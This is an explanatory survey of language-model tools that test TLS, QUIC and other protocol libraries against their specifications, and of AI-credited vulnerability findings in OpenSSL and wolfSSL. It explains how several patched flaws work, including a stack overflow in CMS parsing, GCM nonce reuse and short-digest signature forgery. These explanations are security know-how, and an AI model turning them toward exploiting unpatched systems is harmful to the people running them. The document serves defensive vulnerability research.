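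One of the bugs it found was in an implementation of Babel, a routing protocol. A Babel router that has lost every usable route to a destination, but still knows of one it cannot currently use, must ask its neighbours for an update. The agent read the function that handles lost routes, then looked up two more functions it needed to check, one of them in another file. After reading all three, it found that the code searched only for usable routes and never sent the request, which could leave the router permanently cut off from that destination. The developers have fixed the bug.

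The team tested RFCAudit on six protocols from two open-source packages, the routing suite FRRouting and the small-device network stack lwIP. Neither TLS nor QUIC was among them. RFCAudit produced 83 reports, of which the researchers judged 68 correct and 15 (18%) false. The 68 correct reports covered 47 distinct bugs. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed or begun to fix 20 of these. Seven of the 20 were already in the projects' records, which leaves 13 of the 40 new bugs confirmed or being fixed. The other 27 were awaiting a response, and no developer had rejected a report.

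Analyzing a protocol cost $5.03 and took 81 minutes on average. All six cost about $30, or 64 cents per distinct bug, excluding the cost of human review of the reports.

The baseline was GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, which received the same RFC sections one at a time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which RFCAudit also used, only 20% of Copilot's sampled reports were correct. With GPT-4o, Copilot produced 1,315 reports, and 11% of the sample were correct. The researchers checked only 166 reports from each of these two runs, so the bug totals (26 and 16) can't be fairly compared with RFCAudit's. They did check all 215 reports from Copilot with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found 37 distinct bugs. RFCAudit found 47, which is a modest lead. The difference in review effort is larger, since a reviewer would read about six Copilot reports for each distinct bug and fewer than two from RFCAudit.

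Most of that saving comes from the agent's review of its own work. When Zheng and colleagues switched the review off, the share of false reports rose from 18% to 64%, while the number of bugs found fell only from 47 to 44. In this experiment, the model caught most of its own misreadings. Removing the summaries hurt the search more, reducing the number of bugs found to 26.

RFCAudit never runs the program, though, so a misreading that survives the review ends up in the report. *ProtocolGuard* (Song, Pei and colleagues, 2026) follows static analysis with fuzzing, which runs the program to verify suspected violations. It first extracts rules from the specification and uses a model to guide "program slicing", which cuts a program down to the statements that bear on one rule. Villa and colleagues note that the model also writes assertions and supplies test cases.

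An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false, so it can expose a logic flaw that would otherwise give no visible sign. If Erlang's TLS client had asserted, before reporting success, that the server had proved its identity, the program would have stopped on the first connection without a certificate. But the model may write an assertion that misstates the rule, in which case correct code fails it. The fuzzer also has to reach the assertion under the right conditions, so a run without a failure does not prove that the code is correct.

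### Testing the running program

Microsoft does not publish the source of Schannel, the TLS component of Windows, so testers outside the company cannot read its code and can only send it messages and watch the replies. *SemFuzz* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system for testing implementations like this, which ran on GPT-4o.

SemFuzz first records real traffic to get valid messages it can alter. A language model then goes through the RFC paragraph by paragraph and writes rules, each covering how the sender must build a message and how the receiver must react. For each rule, the model plans a violation and notes the reaction to expect under the RFC. It describes the change as a list of simple edits (add, remove or update a field), and ordinary software applies them and corrects the length fields. The system then sorts the library's reply into "normal" or "error" and compares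 it with the expected reaction. Because there are only two categories, a library that rejects a bad message with the wrong alert still passes.

The experiment covered TLS 1.3, DNS, IPv6 and HTTP/1.1. To measure how well the model wrote rules, eight master's students annotated the four RFCs by hand and experts settled their disagreements, which gave 624 rules for TLS. About 80% of the model's TLS rules matched a human one. The model found 85% of the human rules, and the later steps could not test the 15% it missed.

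SemFuzz reported 16 candidate vulnerabilities across seven implementations, and developers confirmed 10 of them. Two of the confirmed flaws, CVE-2023-28233 and CVE-2023-28234, were in Schannel, and Microsoft has fixed both. In each case, the code skipped a check that the RFC requires on an incoming message, which led to a memory error. Developers confirmed none of the three candidates in OpenSSL, and SemFuzz reported none in LibreSSL, which is derived from OpenSSL.

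Of the six failures, two occurred because the model planned or built the test wrongly, and two because of the researchers' server settings. In the other two, the software did depart from the RFC, but its developers did not count the flaw as a vulnerability because they thought it too hard to exploit. One of these flaws broke the same rule that Schannel had broken. The false-positive rate is therefore 37.5% for finding vulnerabilities and 25% for finding non-compliance.

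Sun and colleagues describe five of the ten flaws as previously unknown, but they acknowledge that an earlier version of SemFuzz, with no language model, found two of them. Four of the five also have CVE numbers dated 2021 to 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The version with GPT-4o almost certainly found those four again after Microsoft had catalogued them, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. That leaves one flaw, in Windows' DNS server, that could have been new when this version found it.

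The comparison with older tools is less affected by this, since all of them were tested on the same software for 24 hours. SemFuzz found ten flaws, BLEEM five, HDiff two, ChatAFL one and Fuzztruction-Net none. But HDiff handles only HTTP, ChatAFL handles only text protocols, and Fuzztruction-Net needs source code. BLEEM was the only older tool that could run on all seven targets, so the most meaningful comparison is between SemFuzz's ten flaws and BLEEM's five. BLEEM also found a flaw in certificate parsing that SemFuzz missed, because the rules for certificates are in a different RFC from the one the model was given. The paper doesn't report a cost in dollars.

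*CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) compares implementations' responses with one another instead of with an expected response. It uses GPT-5 to read an RFC one section at a time and copy out, word for word, each sentence that restricts what a sender may do. For each sentence, the model writes three to eleven tests that lie just inside or just outside the limit. Differential testing then identifies the tests on which the implementations disagree. The model scores each disagreement from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be a bug and groups those that concern the same sentence. People inspect the highest-scoring ones.

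In 38 implementations of five protocols, the team found 42 bugs. Maintainers had acknowledged 26 of them and fixed 18. The QUIC part covered 15 servers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrictions taken from the TLS 1.3 RFC | 136 |
| Tests | 328 |
| Tests on which the servers disagreed | 16 |
| Disagreements that scored high enough to inspect | 6 |
| Left after grouping | 5 |
| Bugs | 2 |
| Bugs fixed | 1 |

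The fixed bug was in kwik, a QUIC library written in Java. The library completed a handshake with a client that offered only TLS 1.2, although QUIC requires TLS 1.3.

Finding only two bugs in 15 servers should not count as evidence that QUIC servers follow their specifications. Every test altered the opening ClientHello message and recorded only whether the handshake succeeded. The tests did not cover the rules in QUIC's own RFCs on streams, flow control, packet types or changes of address, where most mistakes in a QUIC library can occur. Email servers, by contrast, return a numbered code for each command, and they disagreed on 526 of 630 tests.

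Singha and colleagues compared CornerCase with cut-down versions of itself instead of with another tool. Asked to write tests directly from the whole TLS RFC, GPT-5 wrote 20, and the QUIC servers agreed on all of them. Working section by section, it wrote 230 tests and found eight disagreements. When it also copied out the restrictions first, it wrote 344 tests and found 20 disagreements. The full method, which adds the text of cross-referenced sections, found 16. This is good evidence for giving the model small pieces of text, but nobody inspected the low-scoring disagreements to see how many real bugs the model had discarded.

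The system also depends on the RFC stating a rule outright. The researchers cite Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that leaked memory from OpenSSL servers, as a case where the rule is only implied. The general limitation is real, but Heartbleed is an odd example of it, because the RFC for the affected feature does require a receiver to discard a message whose stated length is too large.

Alshaali, Tu and colleagues came closer to checking code against the QUIC standard in *A Binary and System Integrated Analysis Approach for Securing the QUIC Protocol* (July 2026), though they did not search for departures from it. Agents examined four compiled QUIC servers for defences named in the standard, such as the limit on data sent to an unconfirmed address. Claude Sonnet 4 then had to identify which of six attacks each server had faced. It was right in 11 of 24 cases when given both the program analysis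 and the network records, in nine with the program analysis alone and in six with the network records alone. These scores are low, and the test was small. More usefully, the study found that some defences were present in the program but never ran during an attack. This is not necessarily non-compliance, because some of QUIC's defences are optional, but it means that finding a defence in a library's code is weak evidence that it protects anyone.

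### How faithfully a model writes tests

In all these systems, someone has to trust that the test matches the rule. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, June 2026) measured how often it does, using GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model. The study tested how 48 cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS, check a common type of RSA signature that many certificates carry. It did not test TLS or QUIC connections.

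To produce such a signature, the signer hashes the message and places the hash in a block with a fixed layout:

EM = 00 || 01 || PS || 00 || T

Here T holds the hash and the name of the hash function, and PS is padding of FF bytes. The signature is S = EMᵈ mod n, where d is the signer's secret exponent. The verifier computes Sᵉ mod n with the public exponent e, which gives back EM, and must then check every byte of the layout. If it ignores some of them, a forger can choose those bytes freely, and this has sometimes been enough to forge a signature without knowing d.

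The researchers wrote a grammar of this layout by hand, with 20 rules for its structure and 8 constraints on lengths and values. A program then made 1,500 variants of the grammar through random changes, such as removing a field or swapping two. For each variant, the model wrote a Python script to generate matching inputs, and each script contributed 20. The oracle came from Morpheus, an earlier tool with a formally verified model of the format, so there was little doubt about which inputs a library should accept.

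The method reproduced 10 of the 13 types of violation that Morpheus had found, including all five that could allow forgery. It also found one discrepancy that Morpheus had not reported. In the current versions of OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS, it found only compatibility problems.

It achieved this even though most of the scripts were wrong. Nearly all of them ran (99.8%), but only 17.5% faithfully implemented the grammar they were given. The most common clear error was in the length of the padding. For a block of k bytes, the correct length is

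|PS| = k − 3 − |T|

With a 2,048-bit key, k is 256. With the hash function SHA-256, T is 51 bytes long, which leaves 202 bytes of padding. If an alteration makes another field longer, the padding has to shrink by the same amount. In 27% of the scripts, the model made the intended change but miscalculated the padding length, often by using a fixed number.

The 17.5% figure somewhat understates the model's performance, because in 440 cases the random changes had produced a self-contradictory grammar that no script could satisfy. Excluding those cases, about a quarter of the scripts were faithful. Wrong scripts don't cause false positives, because they still produce malformed signatures and Morpheus still gives the right verdict on them. They do cause missed flaws. Kozyreva and Hoque traced all three missing types to scripts that failed to make a change the grammar called for. They also found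 that the faulty scripts produced varied output and appeared to work, so counting successful runs alone would not have revealed the problem.

In SemFuzz, 79% of the TLS test cases were valid when the model listed edits and ordinary software built the message, compared with 6% when the model changed the bytes itself. Chai's certificate builder divides the work the same way. Models, at least those these teams used, seem to be much better at choosing what to test than at encoding it.

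### When the specification leaves room

A system that compares code with an RFC needs the RFC to give a definite answer, and sometimes it does not. Chai, by Villa and colleagues, uses these cases. Half of the system searches for disagreements between certificate libraries, and the other half follows an ambiguity from a library into the applications that depend on it.

The login-token library accepted keys from inside the token. Comparing it with the standard would not have revealed a problem, because the danger came from what applications assumed about the library. For an ambiguity like this, Chai uses a map built from 50,000 important open-source repositories to find which projects use the library, directly or through other packages. An agent then checks each project for that assumption. If the project seems to make it, the agent sets up the application on an isolated machine and tries to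 demonstrate the problem. People review the result before anyone reports it.

The main advantage of this approach is that its question is narrow, so the agent no longer has to guess what kind of flaw to look for. The approach also avoids repeating the same library analysis for every application.

The June 2026 study covers the 13 certificate libraries, 23 libraries that handle login tokens called JWTs, and 11 that handle SAML, a format for single sign-on. It did not test TLS handshakes or QUIC, although TLS clients rely on the same certificate checks. The team ran the search with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Kimi K2.6. All four found disagreements in every format for tens of dollars, and none was best throughout. Chai found 147 patterns of disagreement over certificates, including 132 that no older tool in the comparison found.

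The paper's figure of over 100 vulnerabilities is much less certain than its two patched flaws in wolfSSL. Most of the total comes from applications. The team shortlisted 300 projects that might have inherited one of two ambiguities, and the agent's first pass produced demonstrations for 159. The researchers were still checking which of the 159 were real vulnerabilities. Until they finish, nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for this half of the system.

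### What these comparisons can measure

| Study | Model and date | TLS or QUIC tested? | Flaws | False reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (RFCAudit) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2025 | Neither | 47 bugs, 20 confirmed or being fixed | 18% | $5.03 per protocol |
| Sun and colleagues (SemFuzz) | GPT-4o, March 2026 | TLS 1.3 | 10 confirmed of 16 | 37.5% | – |
| Singha and colleagues (CornerCase) | GPT-5, June 2026 | TLS handshake in QUIC servers | 42 bugs, 26 acknowledged; 2 in QUIC | – | – |
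| Kozyreva and Hoque | GPT-5-nano, June 2026 | Neither, only signature checks | 10 of 13 known types, 1 new | – | – |
| Villa and colleagues (Chai) | Four models, June 2026 | Neither, only certificate checks | 2 patched in wolfSSL, most others under review | – | $52.50 for the certificate search |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because each team chose its own software and its own definition of a flaw. Comparisons are sound within a study, where two methods are tested on the same software and ideally use the same model. The clearest example is RFCAudit's 82% against Copilot's 20%, both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the signature study, the researchers could also count what their method missed, because Morpheus had already established 13 types of violation. Nobody has such a list for a TLS or QUIC library.

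The model's contribution is less clear. Sun and colleagues swapped GPT-4o for GPT-5 and two versions of Google's Gemini, and each variant found nine or ten flaws. They conclude that the results depend mostly on the tool's design. But all the tools together found only 11 flaws in that software, so a better model had almost no room to improve the result. In the RFCAudit study, moving Copilot from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet raised the share of correct reports from 20% to 36%, with no change in method. If general-purpose agents keep improving like that, they may eventually do the work of RFCAudit's index and review themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and only a new run on the same software would show how much of the advantage remains.

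Bug counts also don't show how serious the bugs are. RFCAudit's total counts a missing format check the same as an error that leaves a router permanently cut off. CornerCase counts an email server that tolerates missing brackets the same as a router that accepts a looping route. Neither study tried to turn its findings into attacks. Chai's agents do attempt working demonstrations against complete applications, but those findings are still under review. Microsoft accepted and fixed the TLS flaws in Schannel, which shows that they were real but not how much effort an attacker would have needed to exploit them.

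## Flaws found in OpenSSL

When OpenSSL's developers accept a report as a vulnerability, they publish an advisory that gives its severity, the affected versions, who reported it and usually when. These advisories are stronger evidence than most experiments because the maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability and gain nothing from a high total.

OpenSSL's judgements of flaws can differ a lot from those of outsiders. OpenSSL rates flaws Low, Moderate, High or Critical and, as The Hacker News notes, does not use CVSS scores. It also fixes some reported problems without calling them vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the security team at Okta, a login company, described a way to make TLS servers hold on to memory. According to a post on the mailing list oss-sec, OpenSSL changed the code but treated the change only as a "bug or hardening" fix.

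The advisories list people and their employers, and only occasionally a tool. A credit to someone at an AI company therefore strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found the flaw. People credited without a company name may also have used AI.

### AISLE's first fifteen flaws

AISLE, a security company, began searching OpenSSL with its AI system in August 2025. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025) lists three flaws fixed in the OpenSSL release of 30 September 2025, two rated Moderate and one Low. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, AISLE's co-founder Stanislav Fort counts "three of four" for that month, but the advisory lists only three, all of which appear to be AISLE's. One of the three was a 15-year-old memory error in the code that decrypts password-protected messages.

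The release of 27 January 2026 fixed twelve flaws, one rated High, one Moderate and ten Low. OpenSSL's own record, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits AISLE staff with finding all twelve. A researcher at another company, Metadust, shares credit for the Moderate one.

The high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was in the code for CMS (Cryptographic Message Syntax), a format for signed and encrypted messages such as secure email. A CMS message encrypted with a cipher like AES-GCM includes an initialization vector (IV), which the recipient needs to decrypt it. OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking that it would fit, so an oversized IV overwrote the memory beyond the buffer. The stack also holds the address of the code the program will run next.

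OpenSSL made this copy before checking that the message was authentic, so an attacker didn't need a key. The simplest result is a crash. To run code, an attacker would also have to get past the target system's defences, such as compiler checks that detect a damaged stack. OpenSSL says that success depends on these defences but still calls the flaw a severe risk. The attack also requires a program that reads messages in CMS or the older PKCS#7 format from untrusted senders. A mail gateway might do that, but a web server that uses OpenSSL only for TLS does not.

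Two of the January flaws were in the code for TLS and QUIC connections, and both were rated Low.

- CVE-2025-15468 could crash a program that used QUIC. Some applications ask OpenSSL to look up the cipher suites in a client's opening message. On a QUIC connection, an unknown suite made the lookup read from an invalid address. Few QUIC applications use this function.
- CVE-2025-66199 concerned compressed certificates in TLS 1.3. The sender states how large the certificate will be once unpacked, and OpenSSL set aside that much memory without applying its usual limit. An attacker could tie up about 22 MiB per connection. A server was exposed only if it asked its clients for certificates.

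Nine of the twelve flaws were memory errors, but AISLE also found two logic flaws. In one, OpenSSL's command-line tool, when used with certain algorithms, signed only the first 16 MB of a larger file but reported success. Someone could then change the rest of the file, and a recipient who checked the signature with the same tool would not notice.

### Other searchers arrive

SecurityWeek reported that the OpenSSL release of 7 April 2026 fixed seven flaws, one rated Moderate in severity and six rated Low. AISLE had found five of the Low-severity flaws. Other teams, including Anthropic and a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, had separately reported three of those five.

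In its June advisory, OpenSSL (2026) listed 18 flaws: one High, five Moderate and twelve Low. It credited AISLE with reporting two and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic with reporting seven, five of them alone. It credited Thai Duong of the security company Calif with reporting the High flaw, CVE-2026-45447, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Because of this flaw, OpenSSL freed memory that the application still needed when it verified certain PKCS#7 messages. Using that memory again could crash the application or, in some programs, might let an attacker run code.

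All seven of Gaynor's flaws are logic flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-42769, affected CMP, a protocol that devices use to obtain and renew certificates. When a certificate authority replaces its main key, it signs the new certificate with the old key so that clients can trust the new one. Because of a typo, OpenSSL put the wrong certificate into this check, which made the check useless, but OpenSSL continued as if it had verified a signature, as Erlang's client did. Someone who already held high-level credentials in the system could have made clients trust a false authority.

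Gaynor reported all seven on 16 and 17 April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Seven subtle flaws in two days suggest an automated search, but OpenSSL's advisory does not name a tool for any of them.

The numbers of flaws credited to each team in the April and June releases are not a fair comparison of their systems, because they depend on when each team started, how long it searched and what others had already found. After the April release, AISLE argued that a well-designed system of several models finds more than a single powerful one, because it had found five flaws and Anthropic only one. The June release had eight credits involving Anthropic or Claude and two for AISLE, which by the same reasoning would prove the opposite.

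### August to December 2026

OpenSSL published three advisories in August. On the 5th, OpenSSL (2026) announced a low-severity flaw that let a malicious server gradually use up the memory of some TLS clients. On the 13th, it announced another low-severity flaw, in which a QUIC server did not limit the number of connections waiting for the application to accept them. For the second flaw, OpenSSL (2026) credits Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits, "in collaboration with OpenAI".

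The *OpenSSL Security Advisory* of 25 August (Mraz, 2026) is the largest of the three and lists three Moderate and six Low flaws. Two more of its credits mention OpenAI, one of them also for the fix, and none of its credits went to AISLE. The most serious QUIC flaw, CVE-2026-18798, made a server free the same memory twice when it failed to set up a new connection. An attacker could use this to crash the server, but Mraz considers it highly improbable that anyone could use it to run code.

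The next release, on 29 September, fixed 14 flaws, including five in QUIC, according to the blogger RodHat's *OpenSSL 4.0.3 patches 14 CVEs* (2026). The one rated High, CVE-2026-84782, was in DTLS, which resends a handshake message if no reply arrives in time. If OpenSSL had to resend a message while a larger one was only partly sent, it read from the wrong place in memory. It could then send leftover data to the other side unencrypted, or crash. The Hacker News credits Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon with reporting the flaw and does not mention AI. OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can cause the necessary timing.

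One of the September fixes was incomplete. As a result, OpenSSL announced another flaw in November, along with three others, all rated Low severity, according to *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

*OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports that the latest release, on 1 December, fixed 16 flaws, three rated Moderate and 13 Low. One Moderate flaw affected connections that use Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides which site a client is visiting. OpenSSL could fail to check the server's name properly, which might let an attacker impersonate the server. Another Moderate flaw let attackers without an account exhaust a server's memory during the handshake, even with default settings. Linuxiac does not say who found any of the 16 flaws.

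### Which parts of the library had flaws

OpenSSL implements much more than TLS and QUIC, so the table sorts the flaws from September 2025, January, June and August by where the faulty code is.

| Part of the library | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jun 2026 | Aug 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS, DTLS and QUIC connections | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Certificate checking | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Message, key-file and related data formats | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
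| CMP (requesting and renewing certificates) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ciphers, signatures and key agreement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 44 |

Only nine of the 44 flaws, six of them in QUIC, were in the code that runs TLS, DTLS or QUIC connections. Nearly twice as many were in code that handles formats such as CMS, PKCS#7 and PKCS#12, a file format for storing private keys.

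Each of the nine connection flaws let an attacker crash a program or use up its memory, but none let anyone read or alter another person's traffic. OpenSSL rated three of them Moderate and six Low. The only two flaws rated High among the 44 were in code that handles message formats. Credits suggest AI involvement in four of the nine connection flaws, two credited to AISLE and two to Trail of Bits with OpenAI.

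File formats may be easier for an agent to test because it can write a malformed file, pass it to one function and see whether ASan reports an error. To test QUIC, it first has to set up a connection and bring it into the right state. But protocol code has accounted for a larger share of the flaws since the summer. At least six of the 14 flaws in the September 2026 release and at least seven of the 16 in December were in TLS, DTLS or QUIC code. The people and agents looking for flaws may have moved on from file formats, or the newer code may contain more mistakes, as OpenSSL added its QUIC server only in version 3.5, in 2025.

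Much of the other flawed code is old. Fort says that three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, so they went undetected through more than 25 years of human review and, later, heavy fuzzing. The DTLS flaw from September 2026 affected every branch back to 1.0.2, which was first released in 2015.

A library can avoid flaws by leaving code out. When BoringSSL's developers created it from a copy of OpenSSL, they removed the PKCS#7 and CMS code responsible for two of the most serious June flaws. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) reports that the June flaws did not affect BoringSSL.

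### AISLE's system and its fixes

AISLE has published only a general description of its system. It says the system uses several models to build an understanding of a codebase and gives each model the work it does best, such as broad scanning, closer analysis or sorting the findings. The system then writes a proposed fix. In its accounts of its OpenSSL work, the company does not name the models or give the cost per flaw or the number of reports that OpenSSL rejected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate or compare the system's efficiency with that of the research systems.

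The fixes are easier to check. OpenSSL's record lists AISLE staff among the developers of five of the twelve January fixes, and Fort says AISLE contributed fixes for ten of the first 20 flaws it found. According to Fort, the system wrote these patches and the maintainers accepted them with few or no changes. A fix has to work in every supported version without breaking anything else, so this is good evidence that the system can do more than spot suspicious code. The patches also save maintainers work.

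The system also checks proposed changes to OpenSSL before they are released. AISLE says these checks led to six fixes that never needed a CVE. Fort mentions one in the code for OCSP, a way of checking whether a certificate is still valid. It fixed a double free, an error in which a program releases the same memory twice. Another double free in OpenSSL's OCSP code did reach users, and the June release fixed it. AISLE and two other parties had reported it.

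AISLE sells this system, so it has an interest in how people read the results. OpenSSL assigned the credits and severity ratings, but AISLE itself says the system works autonomously. In November 2026 the AI company Cohere acquired AISLE, which now operates as Cohere Cyber.

### Finding the same flaw twice

AISLE reported CVE-2026-28386 to OpenSSL on 6 January 2026, and Gaynor, at Anthropic, reported the same flaw on 10 March. On certain recent processors, OpenSSL could read up to 15 bytes past the end of a buffer when using AES in CFB mode, which TLS does not use. At worst, the program would crash. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, the same as the flaw in Erlang's TLS client.

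Fort believes that Gaynor probably used Mythos Preview, and says that AISLE wrote the fix. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both teams with the fix.

Fort also treats AISLE's two-month lead as a sign that the system around a model matters more than the model. One flaw found by both teams is weak evidence for that, especially because AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since the previous August. The case is better evidence that several teams can become able to find a flaw at about the same time, even after it has gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL released the fix on 7 April, 91 days after AISLE's report, and the second team found the flaw in that period, while it was still secret and unpatched.

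Such double finds have become common:

| Release or advisory | Flaws | Credits to AISLE | Credits naming Anthropic, Claude or OpenAI | Flaws with more than one independent finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 1 | at least 3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

At least 14 of the 46 flaws (30%) had more than one finder before the fix came out. Four parties reported the CMS flaw CVE-2026-34182 between 12 March and 28 May, and three reported the OCSP double free within two weeks.

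An attacker with similar tools could presumably find the same flaws. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than 30%, since anyone who plans to use or sell a flaw will not report it to OpenSSL. A maintainer who receives a report should therefore assume that someone else may already know about the flaw or will find it within weeks.

The figure does not apply to every flaw in OpenSSL. Flaws that several people find are probably easier to spot, and harder ones may go unfound for years. A few busy searchers also account for much of the overlap. Bhabani Sankar Das was among the finders in five of the ten double finds in June and August. Some finders may also have used the same models, which would make them more likely to find the same flaws.

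A published fix can also help people find similar flaws. Two of the flaws fixed on 7 April could cause crashes because the CMS code did not check whether an optional part of a message was present. By 18 May, four separate parties had reported a third flaw of the same kind in another part of that code. They may have found it independently of the April release, but the first report arrived 13 days after that release.

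## Flaws found in wolfSSL, Botan, QUIC stacks and other libraries

The company wolfSSL says it checks its embedded TLS library, also called wolfSSL, with automated tests of every change, static analysis, fuzzing, outside audits and two AI analysis tools of its own. In spring 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on the library. The findings led to eight CVEs and prompted wolfSSL to release version 5.9.1 on 8 April, the day after Carlini and colleagues announced the model.

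wolfSSL was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Opus and other models, and says that none of them found what Mythos Preview did. Maintainers have little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their own library, so this is good evidence that the flaws had survived a lot of ordinary testing. It is weaker evidence about the models, because wolfSSL does not say which files the other models read, how often they ran or what tools they had.

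### Eight CVEs or thirteen

Anthropic (2026) lists 13 wolfSSL CVEs on its public dashboard of disclosed flaws. They come from 12 findings, one of which received two CVE numbers. The table sorts the CVEs by how wolfSSL credits and dates them.

| CVE-2026- | Number | wolfSSL's account |
|---|---|---|
| 5194, 5446, 5447, 5466, 5477, 5500, 5501, 5503 | 8 | The 5.9.1 release notes credit Anthropic, or Calif with Claude |
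| 5479 | 1 | Same credit and release, but missing from the notes |
| 5295, 5448 | 2 | Same release, but the credit goes to the Korea Institute of Energy Technology (KENTECH) |
| 6678, 12340 | 2 | The fix came in the next release, 5.9.2 |

wolfSSL does not list its eight, but they are almost certainly the ones in the first row. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reproduces the notes, and exactly eight of their entries thank Anthropic or Calif. The ninth, CVE-2026-5479, appears only on the full list of vulnerabilities that wolfSSL maintains.

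Other people also found at least three of the 13 flaws. KENTECH reported two, and *WolfSSL wolfSSL PKCS#7 OtherRecipientInfo integer underflow vulnerability* (2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, covers CVE-2026-6678. Anthropic's dates do not show who was first. For CVE-2026-5446, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* says the report went to wolfSSL on 7 May, a month after wolfSSL released the fix and thanked Calif for the report.

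### Why a short digest weakens a signature

CVE-2026-5194 is the only one of the 13 that wolfSSL rates Critical. The library didn't check the digest size or the algorithm identifier when it verified signatures, including those on certificates.

A digest is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256. A certificate authority signs the digest of a certificate, so the signature is also valid for any other certificate with the same digest. An attacker who found such a certificate could reuse the signature without knowing the authority's private key.

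If the digest has b bits, a random certificate matches a given digest with probability 1/2^b, so finding a match takes about 2^b attempts. An attacker who can prepare both certificates and get an authority to sign the harmless one needs fewer attempts, because any matching pair of candidates then works. Among n candidates there are about n²/2 pairs, each matching with probability 1/2^b, so a match becomes likely when n²/2 is close to 2^b, or n is around 2^(b/2).

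| Digest length | Attempts to match one given certificate | Attempts to find any matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 |
| 160 bits | 2^160 | 2^80 |
| 64 bits | 2^64 | 2^32 |

An ordinary computer can make 2^32 attempts, about four billion, in minutes. The best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^128 steps, so such keys are paired with 256-bit digests. With a 64-bit digest, the attacker would attack the digest instead of the key. The verifier has to enforce the minimum digest length itself because the certificate comes from the other side of the connection, which may be the attacker.

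Outside assessments of the flaw's severity differ widely. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 and includes a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation on 21 April. *CVE-2026-5194* from Debian, the Linux distribution, classes it as a minor issue. Its description adds that the attacker must know the authority's public key, but those keys are public by design. More importantly, the flaw affects ECDSA signature checks only in builds that also enable EdDSA or ML-DSA, two other signature schemes.

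### Why a nonce must not repeat

In CVE-2026-5446, wolfSSL reused the same nonce for successive TLS 1.2 records when encrypting them with the Korean cipher ARIA in GCM mode.

GCM uses the key and the nonce to produce a keystream S, a string of random-looking bits, and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (⊕) to give the ciphertext C. If two records share a nonce, they share a keystream:

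C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Because the keystream has cancelled out, an eavesdropper who can guess part of one record, such as the standard opening of a web request, can read the same part of the other without the key. wolfSSL lists a related flaw, CVE-2026-55967, in which a single AES-GCM message of more than 64 GiB made the keystream repeat, and says that this could allow plaintext recovery.

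Reuse also breaks integrity. GCM protects each record with a tag T, which is a checksum of the ciphertext hidden under a mask M. The checksum depends on a secret value H that stays the same as long as the key does, and the mask depends on the nonce. With a repeated nonce, the masks cancel as well:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = checksum_H(C₁) ⊕ checksum_H(C₂)

H is now the only unknown, and the equation has few solutions. Anyone who recovers H can calculate correct tags for altered records, so the receiver can't tell forged records from real ones.

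The flaw arose because wolfSSL handled ARIA in the same branch of code as AES. Unlike its AES routine, its ARIA routine doesn't count records, so the nonce never advanced. The fix gives ARIA its own branch, which advances the nonce every time.

Ordinary use would not have revealed the error. In TLS 1.2, the sender includes the changing part of the GCM nonce in each record and the receiver uses it, so records decrypt normally even if the nonce repeats. In TLS 1.3, each side calculates the nonce itself, so the connection would fail at the second record if the sender's nonce did not change. Few users were exposed, because ARIA support requires a proprietary library and a special build option.

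### Checks that succeeded when they should have failed

Several of the other wolfSSL flaws also involve accepting data that the library should reject. CVE-2026-5500 is the most similar to the digest flaw. When decrypting certain PKCS#7 messages, wolfSSL accepted authentication tags as short as one byte instead of the usual 16. A random guess at a one-byte tag has a 1 in 256 chance of being correct. In CVE-2026-5477, a 32-bit counter of the message length returned to zero after 4 GiB, so an attacker could replace the first 4 GiB of a longer message without invalidating its tag.

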